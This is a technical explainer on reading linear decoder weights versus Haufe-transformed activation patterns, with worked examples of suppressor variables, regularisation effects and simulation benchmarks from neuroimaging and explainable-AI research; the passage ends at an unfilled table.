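The two-class example from Haufe and colleagues, in which the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one, shows every step with realistic noise. The two classes are equally common, with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class the covariance matrix is

[1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The best classifier for such data is a linear discriminant, whose weights are the inverse of this matrix times the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0). Only the ratio of the weights affects the classification, and we found in the first section that it is 1 to 2, so we can use w = (1, 2).

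The transform needs the covariance of all the data, including the variation caused by the difference between the classes. The class means lie 1.5 on either side of zero on x1, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x1 and nothing elsewhere. The total covariance is therefore

[3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for x1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for x2. The variance of the output is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, and dividing by it gives the pattern a = (1, 0). Subtracting the pattern times the output from the features leaves (−2x2, x2). Applying the filter to this remainder gives −2x2 + 2x2 = 0, as the proof requires.

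The correlations with the label given in the first section follow from the same numbers. With the classes coded as 1 and −1, x1 and the output x1 + 2x2 both have a covariance of 1.5 with the label, because x2 has zero covariance with it. The output has a smaller variance than x1, so its correlation with the label is higher, at 1.5/√2.67 = 0.92 compared with 1.5/√3.27 = 0.83 for x1.

### Why a discriminant's pattern is the mean difference

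The pattern in this example points in the same direction as the difference between the class means, and this holds for every linear discriminant fitted without regularisation. Write Δ for the mean difference and C for the within-class covariance. The discriminant's weights are w = C⁻¹Δ. For two classes of equal size, the total covariance is C + ¼ΔΔᵀ, so

Cov(x)w = Cw + ¼Δ(Δᵀw) = (1 + ¼Δᵀw)Δ.

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to Δ. Unequal class sizes change only the factor ¼. The discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance to suppress noisy directions, and the Haufe transform undoes this by multiplying by the covariance. The result also follows because a discriminant's weights are those of a least-squares fit to the class labels, and the pattern for such a fit is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label.

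The theorem calls for the total covariance. For a discriminant, the within-class covariance would give a pattern in the same direction, but for other weights it generally would not. With weights (1, 1) in the Gaussian example, the second feature's entry has the opposite sign to the first's and is 5% as large using the total covariance, but 21% as large using the within-class covariance.

Fel and colleagues explain geometrically what the filter and the mean difference each maximise. For data projected onto a direction of length 1 in feature space, let G be the gap between the class averages and V the total variance. With two classes of equal size, the squared correlation between the projection and the label is G²/(4V). The filter maximises this ratio, whereas the mean difference maximises G alone. In the Gaussian example, the gap is 1.34 and the standard deviation is 0.73 along the filter's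 direction, compared with 3 and 1.81 along the mean difference. The filter separates the classes better because the data vary much less along its direction.

Low-variance directions are hard to estimate from limited data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites a classic result on how far the variances along a sample's principal directions can be from their true values. With 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 400 cases, the estimates range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Fitting a filter involves inverting the covariance, which turns the underestimated variances into the largest multipliers. Computing the mean difference doesn't require this inverse, so patterns are often more stable than weights. In the bone study, the researchers refitted their model on 13 portions of the data and compared the fits by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the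 same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The median similarity between fits was 0.956 for the weights and 0.994 for the patterns.

### Scale, sign and units

An entry in a single output's pattern gives the average change in a feature that goes with a one-unit increase in the output. Doubling all the weights doubles the output and halves the pattern, so the sizes of entries can be compared within a pattern but not across models with differently scaled outputs. An appendix to Haufe and colleagues' paper multiplies by the output's variance where the theorem divides by it, so copying that line produces a discriminant pattern whose entries have the correct relative sizes but the wrong overall scale.

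Researchers who average patterns over people or sessions usually normalise them first. The EEG study *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* subtracted each pattern's average across electrodes and divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average makes zeros nonzero, unless the pattern already averages zero. This procedure turns the heartbeat pattern (1, 0) into (1, −1), which is the original weight vector. Dividing by the pattern's length, as the bone study did, leaves zeros at zero.

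A positive entry means that the feature tends to be higher when the model's output is higher. In a two-class problem, swapping the class names reverses every sign. Partly for this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses absolute values. These don't depend on how the classes are labelled, but they no longer show whether two regions change in opposite directions, which the signed values show under either labelling.

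A two-class decoder's pattern also describes only the difference between the classes. In *Decoding*, a question on the MNE user forum, Camille asked how to extract a separate pattern for each of two conditions, A and B. A reply explained that the model learns only A − B, so no separate patterns exist. A region that responds strongly but equally in both conditions will be blank on the map, and a researcher who wants to see it has to look at each condition's average recording.

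Changing a feature's units has opposite effects on its weight and its pattern entry. An amplifier that makes a feature ten times as large cuts its weight to a tenth but makes its pattern entry ten times as large. To compare features with different units, an analyst can standardise them by dividing each by its standard deviation before fitting. The pattern then ranks features by their correlation with the output, as the structure coefficients in the previous section do.

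Mixing the two scales is an easy mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits linear models to the internal activations of language models. It avoids the mistake by dividing each weight learned on standardised features by that feature's standard deviation before multiplying by the covariance of the original features. In the Gaussian example, the standard deviations are 1.81 and 0.39, so the weights on standardised features are (1.81, 0.77). Multiplying these weights by the covariance of the original features without dividing first gives (5.68, −0.43), which wrongly gives the suppressor a nonzero entry in the pattern.

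### When filters and patterns coincide

Haufe and colleagues state that weights can be read directly only if the features are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated features guarantee that weights and pattern entries have the same signs and zeros, but their relative sizes can still differ, because the transform multiplies each weight by its feature's variance. Fel and colleagues also require the features to have equal variances. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the matching condition for a discriminant, which points along the mean difference if both classes have the same covariance, with equal variance in every direction.

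This stricter condition makes the two vectors match for every possible filter. Without it, a particular filter still matches its pattern if multiplying the filter by Cov(x) changes only its length. For example, if two electrodes record the same signal with independent noise of equal strength, the best filter and its pattern are both proportional to (1, 1), even though the electrodes are correlated.

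In an example for MNE, Gramfort, Trachel and King note that filters and patterns are more alike in magnetic brain recordings (MEG) than in electrical ones (EEG), because the noise in MEG is less correlated between sensors.

For one output, we can also compute the filter from a known pattern. Multiplying the pattern by the inverse of Cov(x) gives, up to scale, the filter that best extracts the signal. Suppose that on another day the heartbeat reaches the second electrode at half strength, so that x2 = 0.5d. The covariance matrix becomes [5, 2; 2, 1], but the pattern is still (1, 0). Multiplying the pattern by the inverse of the new matrix gives the filter (1, −2), which again recovers s exactly. Haufe and colleagues suggest using this method when two datasets share a signal but have different noise.

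### A pattern describes the extracted signal

The transform converts any set of weights, good or bad. Here is what it returns for four sets of weights on the Gaussian data:

| Weights | Correlation of output with label | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.92 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.89 | (1.05, −0.05) |
| (1, 0) | 0.83 | (1, −0.09) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (−2, 1) |

The worse the model isolates the class signal, the more noise its output contains and the more its pattern shows where that noise appears. The last model can't distinguish the classes at all, yet its pattern has the largest entries in the table. Those entries correctly describe how x2's noise is distributed over the two features, but that noise is unrelated to the classes. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a decoder's accuracy on new data before deciding whether its pattern is worth interpreting.

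Even an accurate model's pattern does not describe how the model works. In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) point out that the weights affect the pattern only through the predictions. They trained two models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. One model could use only a box around the ventricles (the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain), and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had average errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their patterns looked very similar and covered areas that the models had never used.

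Mauri and colleagues conclude that the transform should not be used to explain a model's predictions. That is right if the question is which inputs the model relies on. The third electrode from the first section, x3 = s + e, has a pattern entry of 1 even though its weight is zero and the model ignores it. That entry is correct for a researcher who wants to know where the brain response appears. The similar maps would also be expected if ageing affects the whole brain and both models estimate age well.

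## Checking the pattern against single-feature covariances, regularisation and correlated signals

For ordinary least squares with one target, the pattern is, up to scale, the covariance of each feature with the target, so an analyst can compute it one feature at a time without fitting a model. This provides a simple check on a pattern, but it also raises doubts about whether the transform is needed.

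### Why least squares gives the single-feature covariances

Let y be the target and ŷ the model's prediction. The least-squares weights are w = Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y), and putting them into the formula for one output gives

a = Cov(x)w / Var(ŷ) = Cov(x)Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y) / Var(ŷ) = Cov(x, y) / Var(ŷ).

The covariance matrix and its inverse cancel, so the shape of the pattern no longer depends on how the features vary together.

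The result can also be derived without inverting Cov(x). Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so Cov(x, ŷ) must equal Cov(x, y). This holds even when there are more features than cases and Cov(x) has no inverse. Least squares can then usually match every training label exactly, even if the labels are random. The pattern is still the single-feature covariance, however badly the model predicts new cases.

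The quality of the model's fit affects only the scale of the pattern. If R is the correlation between y and ŷ, then Var(ŷ) = R²Var(y), so the pattern equals the coefficients from regressing each feature on the target, divided by R². In the Gaussian example from the previous section, where x1 carries the class and x2 is a suppressor, those coefficients are (1.5, 0) and R² is 0.84, so the pattern is (1.78, 0). For the same regression coefficients, a less accurate model would have a pattern with larger entries.

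A low R also inflates structure coefficients, because each one is the feature's correlation with the target divided by R (Nimon, Zientek and Thompson, 2015, *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*). Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.10 with the target and R is 0.12. Its structure coefficient is 0.10/0.12 = 0.83, which looks impressive even though the whole model explains only about 1.4% of the variance. An analyst who reports a pattern or structure coefficients should report R as well.

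With several targets, the pattern is Cov(x, y)Cov(ŷ)⁻¹. Each column is proportional to the single-feature covariances only if the predictions are uncorrelated with each other.

### Does the transform discard what the model learned?

Researchers fit multivariate models to take account of how the features vary together. If the transform returns a map that could have been made one feature at a time, the modelling seems wasted. Haufe and colleagues concede that, although least squares and linear discriminants improve the prediction of the target, their patterns are no more interpretable than a single-feature analysis. Mauri and colleagues describe the transform as a single-feature regression in which the model's estimates replace the real targets. It is not obvious why anyone should prefer the estimates when the real targets are available.

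For an unregularised model, the objection is correct about the map. But the filter still contains what the model learned about the noise, which improves the predictions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that this can make a decoder more sensitive than separate models of each channel for testing whether a brain region contains particular information. A researcher can use the decoder's accuracy for that test and the single-feature covariances to find where the information appears.

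Mauri and colleagues' method reverses the usual order. They first regress each voxel on the target to get a map for people to interpret, then estimate the covariance of the remaining noise. Multiplying the map by the inverse of that covariance gives the filter used for prediction. Because this produces both the map and the filter, the analyst doesn't need the transform.

The transform is still useful when there is no known target. For example, when independent component analysis is applied to a resting person's EEG, there are no labels with which to compute Cov(x, y). Haufe and colleagues note that an analyst could estimate the signals and their patterns together, but that fitting the filters first and converting them afterwards is computationally easier. Similarly, a hospital with a trained classifier and unlabelled scans from a new group of patients can compute the classifier's pattern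 for that group, but not each feature's covariance with the diagnosis.

The equality also requires squared error and no penalty, so it does not hold exactly for many commonly used models, such as logistic regression and regularised models. Even for least squares, it is guaranteed only on the training data, because errors on new cases may be correlated with the features.

When the pattern and the single-feature covariance differ, the pattern describes the model's output and the covariance describes the label. If a model of the heartbeat data can use only x1, its pattern, (1, 0.8) up to scale, shows that its output still contains the heartbeat. The covariance with the brain response is (1, 0) regardless of the model, so it can't reveal that this model is poor. The pattern is therefore more useful for auditing a model. A researcher who has labels and only wants to know where the labelled signal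 appears can use the covariance and skip the transform.

### What a ridge penalty does to the pattern

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Its weights are (Cov(x) + λI)⁻¹Cov(x, y), where I is the identity matrix. Up to scale, the pattern is

Cov(x)(Cov(x) + λI)⁻¹Cov(x, y).

The matrices no longer cancel. Suppose we describe the data along their principal directions, which are at right angles to each other and along which the data are uncorrelated. If the data have variance v along one of these directions, the penalty multiplies that component of Cov(x, y) by v/(v + λ). In the Gaussian example the variances are 3.30 and 0.12, so with λ = 1 the multipliers are 0.77 and 0.11. The pattern therefore tilts towards the direction in which the data vary most, whether or not that variation is related to the classes.

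The full calculation for λ = 1 is short. With the classes coded as 1 and −1, Cov(x, y) is (1.5, 0), and adding 1 to each variance gives

Cov(x) + I = [4.27, −0.30; −0.30, 1.15].

Multiplying (1.5, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives weights proportional to (1.15, 0.30). The pattern is then proportional to

- x1: 3.27 × 1.15 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 3.67
- x2: −0.30 × 1.15 + 0.15 × 0.30 = −0.30

With these weights, the output's variance is 1.15 × 3.67 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 4.13, and its standard deviation is 2.03. The suppressor x2 has a standard deviation of 0.39, so its correlation with the output is −0.30 / (0.39 × 2.03), or about −0.38, compared with zero without the penalty.

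The transform has not failed here. To cancel the noise in x1, the model must give x2 twice the weight of x1, but the penalty has reduced the weight on x2 to about a quarter of that on x1. Most of the noise remains in the output, and x2 is correlated with that noise. The same calculation for other penalties gives:

| λ | Weights | Pattern | Correlation of x2 with output | Correlation of output with label |
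|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | (1, 1.88) | (1, −0.01) | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.20) | (1, −0.04) | −0.19 | 0.90 |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | (1, −0.08) | −0.38 | 0.85 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | (1, −0.09) | −0.43 | 0.83 |

The weights and patterns in the table are scaled so that the entry for x1 is 1. As λ grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the single-feature covariances, so under a very heavy penalty the weights indicate which feature is associated with the label better than the pattern does. The pattern's entry for x2 stays small because x2 varies little, and the contamination is much easier to see in the correlations.

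Researchers can easily overlook this effect. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the transform to kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that works with similarities between cases. It justifies the transform with an example much like the heartbeat one, in which one brain connection equals the target minus noise, another equals the noise, and weights of 1 and 1 predict the target perfectly. But a ridge penalty prevents this perfect prediction. If the target and the noise both have variance 1, ordinary ridge regression with λ = 1 gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and a pattern proportional to (3, −1). Gjølbye and colleagues more carefully use the unregularised discriminant as their example of a model whose pattern removes suppressors completely.

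A non-zero entry in a regularised model's pattern is not enough to show that the feature is related to the label. If labels are available, the first check is to compute Cov(x, y) on the same cases. In the Gaussian example, this covariance is exactly zero for x2, so the pattern's −0.30 is leftover noise. It also helps to refit with weaker penalties and see whether the entry shrinks towards zero, as it does in the table.

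Stability across refits does not rule out the problem. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* used ridge regression and found 57 features whose pattern entries were in the top tenth by average size and kept their sign in at least 75% of the fits that included them. This is good evidence against chance variation between portions of the data, but noise that a strong penalty leaves in the output would probably appear in every refit with the same sign.

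Regularisation can still help when data are limited, because a model without a penalty may fit chance correlations and extract the signal less accurately. The table does not show this benefit because it uses the true covariances, for which a penalty can only make the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues recommend regularisation when data are scarce, provided the analyst chooses its strength in a statistically sound way, such as by testing on held-out cases.

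### Sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern

Some penalties set many weights to exactly zero, and it is tempting to conclude that the signal appears only in the few remaining features. But each entry of the pattern is proportional to a sum over all the features:

Cov(xj, x1)w1 + Cov(xj, x2)w2 + … + Cov(xj, xn)wn.

Setting the weight of xj to zero removes only one term from the sum that gives xj's entry in the pattern. If a lasso penalty leaves a single feature in the model, the pattern is proportional to that feature's column of the covariance matrix, so every feature correlated with it has a non-zero entry.

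The transform can also recover a redundant voxel that the lasso has dropped. Let x1 = s + e1 and x2 = s + e2, where s has variance 1 and each voxel has independent noise of variance 0.1. If the lasso keeps only x1, the weights are (1, 0) up to scale. The covariances with the output are 1.1 and 1, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0.91). If the noise variance is 1 instead, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0.5), because the output contains much more of x1's noise. This makes x1 look twice as important as x2, although the two voxels have equal single-feature covariances at both noise levels.

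Penalising the weights imposes an assumption about them. Haufe and colleagues argue that it is hard to determine what this assumption implies about the signal, because that depends on the covariance of the data. A sparse weight map is therefore not evidence that a brain process is localised, nor is a smooth one evidence that it is widespread. Forcing the filter and pattern to be identical doesn't solve the problem either. Mauri and colleagues object to an earlier method that does this because the map must then also serve prediction, which they say will bias it as a description of anatomy.

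### When the pattern spreads credit to correlated features

In some cases the weights identify the source of the target and the pattern does not. Suppose that y = x1, that x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, and that both have variance 1. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives a formula for regression weights in terms of the three correlations, which here yields

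w1 = (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 1

w2 = (0.8 − 1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.

The weights are (1, 0) and correctly show that y is x1. The pattern is (1, 0.8), which gives x2 80% as much credit as x1. Comparing the pattern with the single-feature covariances doesn't help, because they are also (1, 0.8).

Haufe and colleagues accept that forward models can't separate correlated signals, but point out that neither can single-feature maps or maps of how accurately each small region decodes the target. They argue that this doesn't make the pattern wrong, because x2 is statistically dependent on the target. In this example, x2 alone explains 64% of the variance of y. The correlation might arise because two brain processes naturally occur together, or because the experimenter presented two stimuli together too often, and no analysis of the recordings can determine which.

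Their reply defends the pattern well as a measure of association, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to find the source. Weights aren't reliable for that either. They succeed here only because the model has a perfect measurement of x1. If the recording of x1 contains independent noise of variance 0.5, the least-squares weights become (0.42, 0.47), and x2 now has the larger weight even though y is still the true value of x1. The single-feature covariances are still (1, 0.8), and the pattern is still proportional to them.

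If the analyst knows what the other signal is, modelling both signals as outputs separates them. In the noise-free example, let the outputs be x1 and x2 themselves. Then W is the identity matrix, and

A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹ = Cov(x)Cov(x)⁻¹ = I.

The pattern of x1 is now (1, 0), and that of x2 is (0, 1). Each pattern holds the other output constant, so the result depends on the choice of the second output. If the second output were x1 + x2, the pattern of x1 would be (1, −1). The transform doesn't determine which signals the analyst should include.

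Mauri and colleagues show the effect in brain scans. They modelled how Alzheimer's disease affects grey matter, and included age as a second known variable because age is related to both the disease and the anatomy. This gave one map for the disease and another for ageing. When they left age out, the disease map also showed the effects of ageing. Researchers face the same choice of whether to include a second variable when two concepts usually appear together in the texts they use to probe a language model.

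### Covariance maps and correlation maps

An analyst who compares a pattern with a single-feature map must also choose between covariance and correlation. Suppose two channels contain a signal of variance 1 at the same strength, with independent noise of variance 1 in one channel and 24 in the other. Both channels have a covariance of 1 with the signal, but their correlations with it are 1/√2 = 0.71 and 1/√25 = 0.20. Local noise lowers the correlation without changing the covariance, so a correlation map can miss a place where the signal is strong but the noise is much stronger. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues compare patterns with covariances.

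Strong artefacts have the opposite effect. Suppose the label has a standard deviation of 1. A brain channel with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label then has a covariance of 1.6 with it. A channel near the eyes that picks up blinks, with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, has a covariance of 2.5, so the covariance map peaks near the eyes. A correlation of 0.05 could easily be chance, since unrelated variables typically have sample correlations of about 0.05 in 400 independent trials.

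Haufe and colleagues say that such a covariance map is not technically wrong, because the artefact is correlated with the label in the data. They suggest a correlation map to highlight channels where the signal is both strong and closely related to the task. Both maps are worth plotting, because a channel with a high covariance may contain an artefact if its correlation is very low, or a real signal under heavy noise if its correlation is modest.

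### Comparing weight, pattern and single-feature covariance

Nimon and colleagues recommend reading weights and structure coefficients together. The comparison reveals suppressors, and a small weight with a large structure coefficient can show that a feature overlaps with others. Checking the single-feature covariance as well shows whether an entry in the pattern reflects the label or only the model's output.

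Before making the comparison, the analyst should multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation, and use repeated samples of the data to judge which values are really different from zero. For unregularised least squares with one target, the pattern and the single-feature covariance must agree on the training data except in scale. A disagreement there points to an error in the code, such as a failure to centre the data. For other models, the combinations suggest the following:

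| Weight | Pattern | Single-feature covariance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, same sign | Large, same sign | The feature carries the signal and the model uses it |
| Large | Near zero | Near zero | Suppressor |
| Large | Large, opposite sign | Large, opposite sign | The feature carries both the signal and noise that the model cancels |
| Near zero | Large | Large | The feature is redundant, or correlated with the real source |
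| Any | Large | Near zero | The output contains noise, perhaps because the penalty is too strong |
| Any | Near zero | Large | The model misses a part of the target that this feature carries |

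## Testing weights and patterns on data with a known answer

In a real brain recording, we don't know which channels carry the signal, so we can't directly check whether a weight map or a pattern locates it better. Researchers therefore test both on simulated data. They choose which channels will contain the signal, generate a dataset, fit a model to it, and measure how closely the weight map and the pattern each match the chosen channels.

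A useful test also needs a distractor, which is an interfering process that has nothing to do with the target but reaches some of the same channels as the signal. Three channels are enough to show its effect:

- x1 = s + 4d + e1 (signal and distractor)
- x2 = s + e2 (signal only)
- x3 = 4d + e3 (distractor only)

The signal s, the distractor d and the three noises are independent, each with variance 1. The planted pattern of the signal is (1, 1, 0). With unlimited data and a least-squares fit, the maps come out as follows, with the weights, pattern and shuffling scores scaled to 1 for x2:

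| Map | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.52 | 1 | −0.48 |
| Pattern | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single-feature covariance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single-feature correlation | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Shuffling score | 2.4 | 1 | 2.0 |

Here x3 is a suppressor, and its weight is almost as large as that of x1. The correlation map correctly leaves out x3, but it makes the signal look three times weaker in x1 than in x2, because the distractor adds so much variance to x1. Shuffling does worst, scoring x3 twice as high as x2 although only x2 carries the signal. This happens because shuffling a feature in a least-squares model raises the squared error by twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, and x3 varies far more than x2.

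### The 64-channel simulation

Haufe and colleagues ran such a test in their original paper, with 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal's pattern had two blobs of opposite sign, in the upper-left and lower-left corners, so the right half of the grid contained no signal. The distractor's pattern had blobs in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so it overlapped with the signal in the upper left.

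Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, mixing 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. The signal was the class label, 1 or −1, plus random variation. The noise was correlated across the channels, with a new random covariance matrix for each dataset.

They fitted three logistic regressions to every dataset: one without a penalty, one with an L1 penalty (the kind used in the lasso) and one with an L2 penalty (the kind used in ridge regression). They converted each set of weights into a pattern in two ways, with the Haufe transform and with the lasso regression of features on outputs. The score for each map was its correlation with the planted pattern across the 64 channels:

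| Map | Correlation with the planted pattern |
|---|---|
| Patterns (all six) | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Single-feature covariance | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Single-feature correlation | 0.87 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |

The six patterns and the covariance map did not differ significantly. The correlation map was less accurate in the upper-left corner, where the distractor hid the signal, as it does for x1 in the small example. The lasso patterns scored slightly lower than the others, but slightly higher with fewer samples.

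All the weight maps had large values in the upper-right corner across datasets, and Haufe and colleagues note that a statistical test would have found these values significantly different from zero. Such a test therefore does not prevent researchers from misreading a suppressor. The weights were otherwise less stable than the patterns because they depend on the noise covariance, which changed with each dataset.

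The L2 penalty brought the weights considerably closer to the known answer, probably because it turned them towards the single-feature covariances, as in the previous section's calculations. The patterns still matched the known answer much better than the penalised weights did.

Haufe and colleagues attribute the 0.44 to ordinary least squares ("OLS") in their text, but they list only logistic regression in their methods section and figure, so "OLS" is probably a slip. If the model had been least squares, its pattern would have had to match the single-feature covariance exactly, and their equal scores would follow algebraically. Logistic regression doesn't guarantee this match, so the close agreement is an empirical result.

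Haufe and colleagues also tested a case in which single-feature covariances are unavailable. They removed the labels from another 100 datasets and used independent component analysis to find the signal. The filters again had large weights in the upper right, and the patterns again resembled the planted signal.

### A benchmark of explanation methods

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023, first posted in 2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues extended this simulation to methods for explaining machine-learning models. They kept the grid and the blobs but used the class label itself as the signal, without added variation. They set the signal's share of the mixture to 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8% and divided the rest equally between distractor and noise. For each share they generated 100 datasets, each with 800 training samples and 200 validation samples.

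Wilming and colleagues fitted unregularised logistic regressions both with scikit-learn and as single-layer neural networks, because some explanation methods work only on networks. Accuracy on the validation samples was 50% with no signal, the same as guessing, and nearly perfect with 8% signal.

A pixel counted as important if the planted pattern was non-zero there. Wilming and colleagues ignored the signs of the importance scores and used two main measures of success:

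- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect map gives 1.
- PREC90 uses a threshold that at least 90% of the unimportant pixels fall below. It is the share of the pixels above that threshold that are important.

They added PREC90 because a model may use only some of the pixels that carry the signal. PREC90 penalizes a method lightly for giving low scores to pixels with signal, but heavily for giving high scores to pixels without it.

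All methods performed at chance when there was no signal. At higher signal strengths they separated:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Best on both measures, near-perfect at 8% signal |
| Single-feature correlation | Next best, but more variable |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME, shuffling | AUROC levelled off at about 0.6 |
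| Anchors | Poor |
| Weights | Worse than the patterns, with false positives in the upper right even at 8% signal |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the pattern to neural networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition pass the output back through a network and divide it among the inputs. Anchors searches for a few features whose values are enough to keep the prediction the same. The version of SHAP tested accounts for correlations between features.

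Several methods, including LIME and shuffling, gave the upper-right blob about as much importance as the upper-left one. Shuffling also gave the upper-right blob much more importance than the lower-left one, where the signal was free of the distractor. The three-channel example has the same ordering.

Wilming and colleagues also scored the explanations that the methods designed for neural networks gave for individual images. PatternNet and PatternAttribution again did best, followed by the gradient, which for a linear model is just the weights. However, for the image they show, the maps from the two best methods barely resembled the image itself and closely matched the methods' average maps. These maps seem to describe the training data more than the individual image.

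In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower-left blob, so the distractor covered the whole signal. PREC90 fell significantly for the methods that assign importance to suppressors, while the pattern and FIRM remained the best of the methods that explain a whole model. Removing x2 from the three-channel example shows why the task is harder. The weights of x1 and x3 are then in the ratio 17 to −16, so the suppressor's weight is 94% as large as the largest weight, compared with 48% when x2 is included.

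The effect of suppressors may differ greatly between fields, so Wilming and colleagues do not claim that these scores apply everywhere. They recommend that researchers run simulations that imitate their own data.

### Evidence that weights can be trusted

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues used special cases with weak signals. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda tested weights on partly real data. They took a five-minute recording from electrodes on the brain surface of a resting epilepsy patient and kept 38 good channels. They divided the recording into trials and assigned each to one of two imaginary conditions, A or B. They then added an artificial response lasting about a second to the A trials on some of the channels.

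They varied the number of channels with a response (from 2 to 38) and the response's signal-to-noise ratio (from 1 to 8). The ratio compares the response with the noise that remains after averaging the B trials, so the response is weaker relative to the noise in a single trial than the ratio suggests. In their example of a real response to pictures of faces, a ratio of about 5 corresponds to an average response of only about half a standard deviation of the baseline activity.

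They fitted two linear classifiers: a support vector machine that maximizes the gap between the classes, and a sparse method, multiple kernel learning, that can drop entire channels. For the support vector machine, they scored each channel by averaging its absolute weights over time. The channel scores had a cosine similarity with the planted response of 0.84 for the support vector machine and 0.72 for the sparse method, averaged over all settings. For the weights at individual time points, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58.

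False positives (high-ranking channels without a planted response) appeared only when the signal was weak. They rarely reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels, and the sparse method produced fewer of them. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, but at signal-to-noise ratios above 4. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda therefore warn against treating single-channel tests as the truth, and conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where two conditions differ.

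This is good evidence that weight maps are not always misleading, but it does not contradict the earlier simulations. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not add a distractor, so the only noise to cancel was in the patient's resting brain activity, and they placed the responses without regard to how that noise was distributed. They also reported no scores for patterns, so we can't tell from their study whether patterns would have done better.

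A linear model still needs a suppressor when the signal is stronger. In the three-channel example, making s ten times as large leaves the weights in the same proportions, because they still have to cancel the distractor in x1. Wilming and colleagues similarly found that the weights highlighted the upper-right corner even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate. However, a stronger signal reduces errors due to chance. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda had 116 trials and about 38,000 features (38 channels at 1,001 time points), so chance differences between the conditions probably caused many of their false positives at low signal strengths.

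The top-ten result is also less reassuring for typical recordings. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that usually only 2 to 20% of channels in real data respond to a given condition, which would be at most seven of 38. Any top ten from a single fit must then include channels that don't respond, unless the model gives those channels zero weight.

### When weights are tolerable

Weights are a reasonable guide to where a signal appears when the informative channels share little noise with the others. If the distractor in the three-channel example has an amplitude of 0.5 instead of 4, the weights become (0.83, 1, −0.17), and the two largest are on the right channels. But x3 still has a small negative weight even though it contains no signal, so even here a non-zero weight doesn't always mean that the signal appears in that channel.

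A heavy ridge penalty can also make weights tolerable, but high accuracy and stability across datasets are not sufficient reasons to trust them.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge it is hard to know which situation a real dataset is in. They suggest combining single-channel tests with the accuracy of a sparse model and of a model that uses all the channels. Comparing the weights with the pattern, as described in the previous section, is a more direct check for suppressors. If the same channels stand out in both, reading the weights does little harm.

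### Do the benchmarks favour patterns by construction?

Patterns were almost bound to win the tests with a planted distractor. In both simulations, the correct answer was the set of channels in which the researchers had planted the signal, and a pattern estimates exactly that. The single-feature covariance does equally well in the 64-channel simulation for the same reason. Wilming and colleagues note that, in a two-feature version of their problem, the Haufe pattern converges to the planted one as the amount of data grows. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that patterns scored well because of how the correct answer was defined.

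Defining the correct answer differently can reverse which method wins. The benchmarks in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) and *Local MDI+* (2025) include linear tasks that work in the other direction, starting with correlated features and calculating the target from a few of them. In one task in *Local MDI+*, the features come from real datasets and the expected target is the sum of five of them. Only the features in the formula for the target count as relevant, even if many others are also correlated with it.

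Weights have the advantage in such a task. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* includes a classification problem in which the correlation between features falls off with distance and the relevant features have coefficients of alternating sign. For a simple version of this, let neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.9 and features two places apart a correlation of 0.81, all with variance 1, and let y = x1 − x2. The results for the first three features are:

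| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
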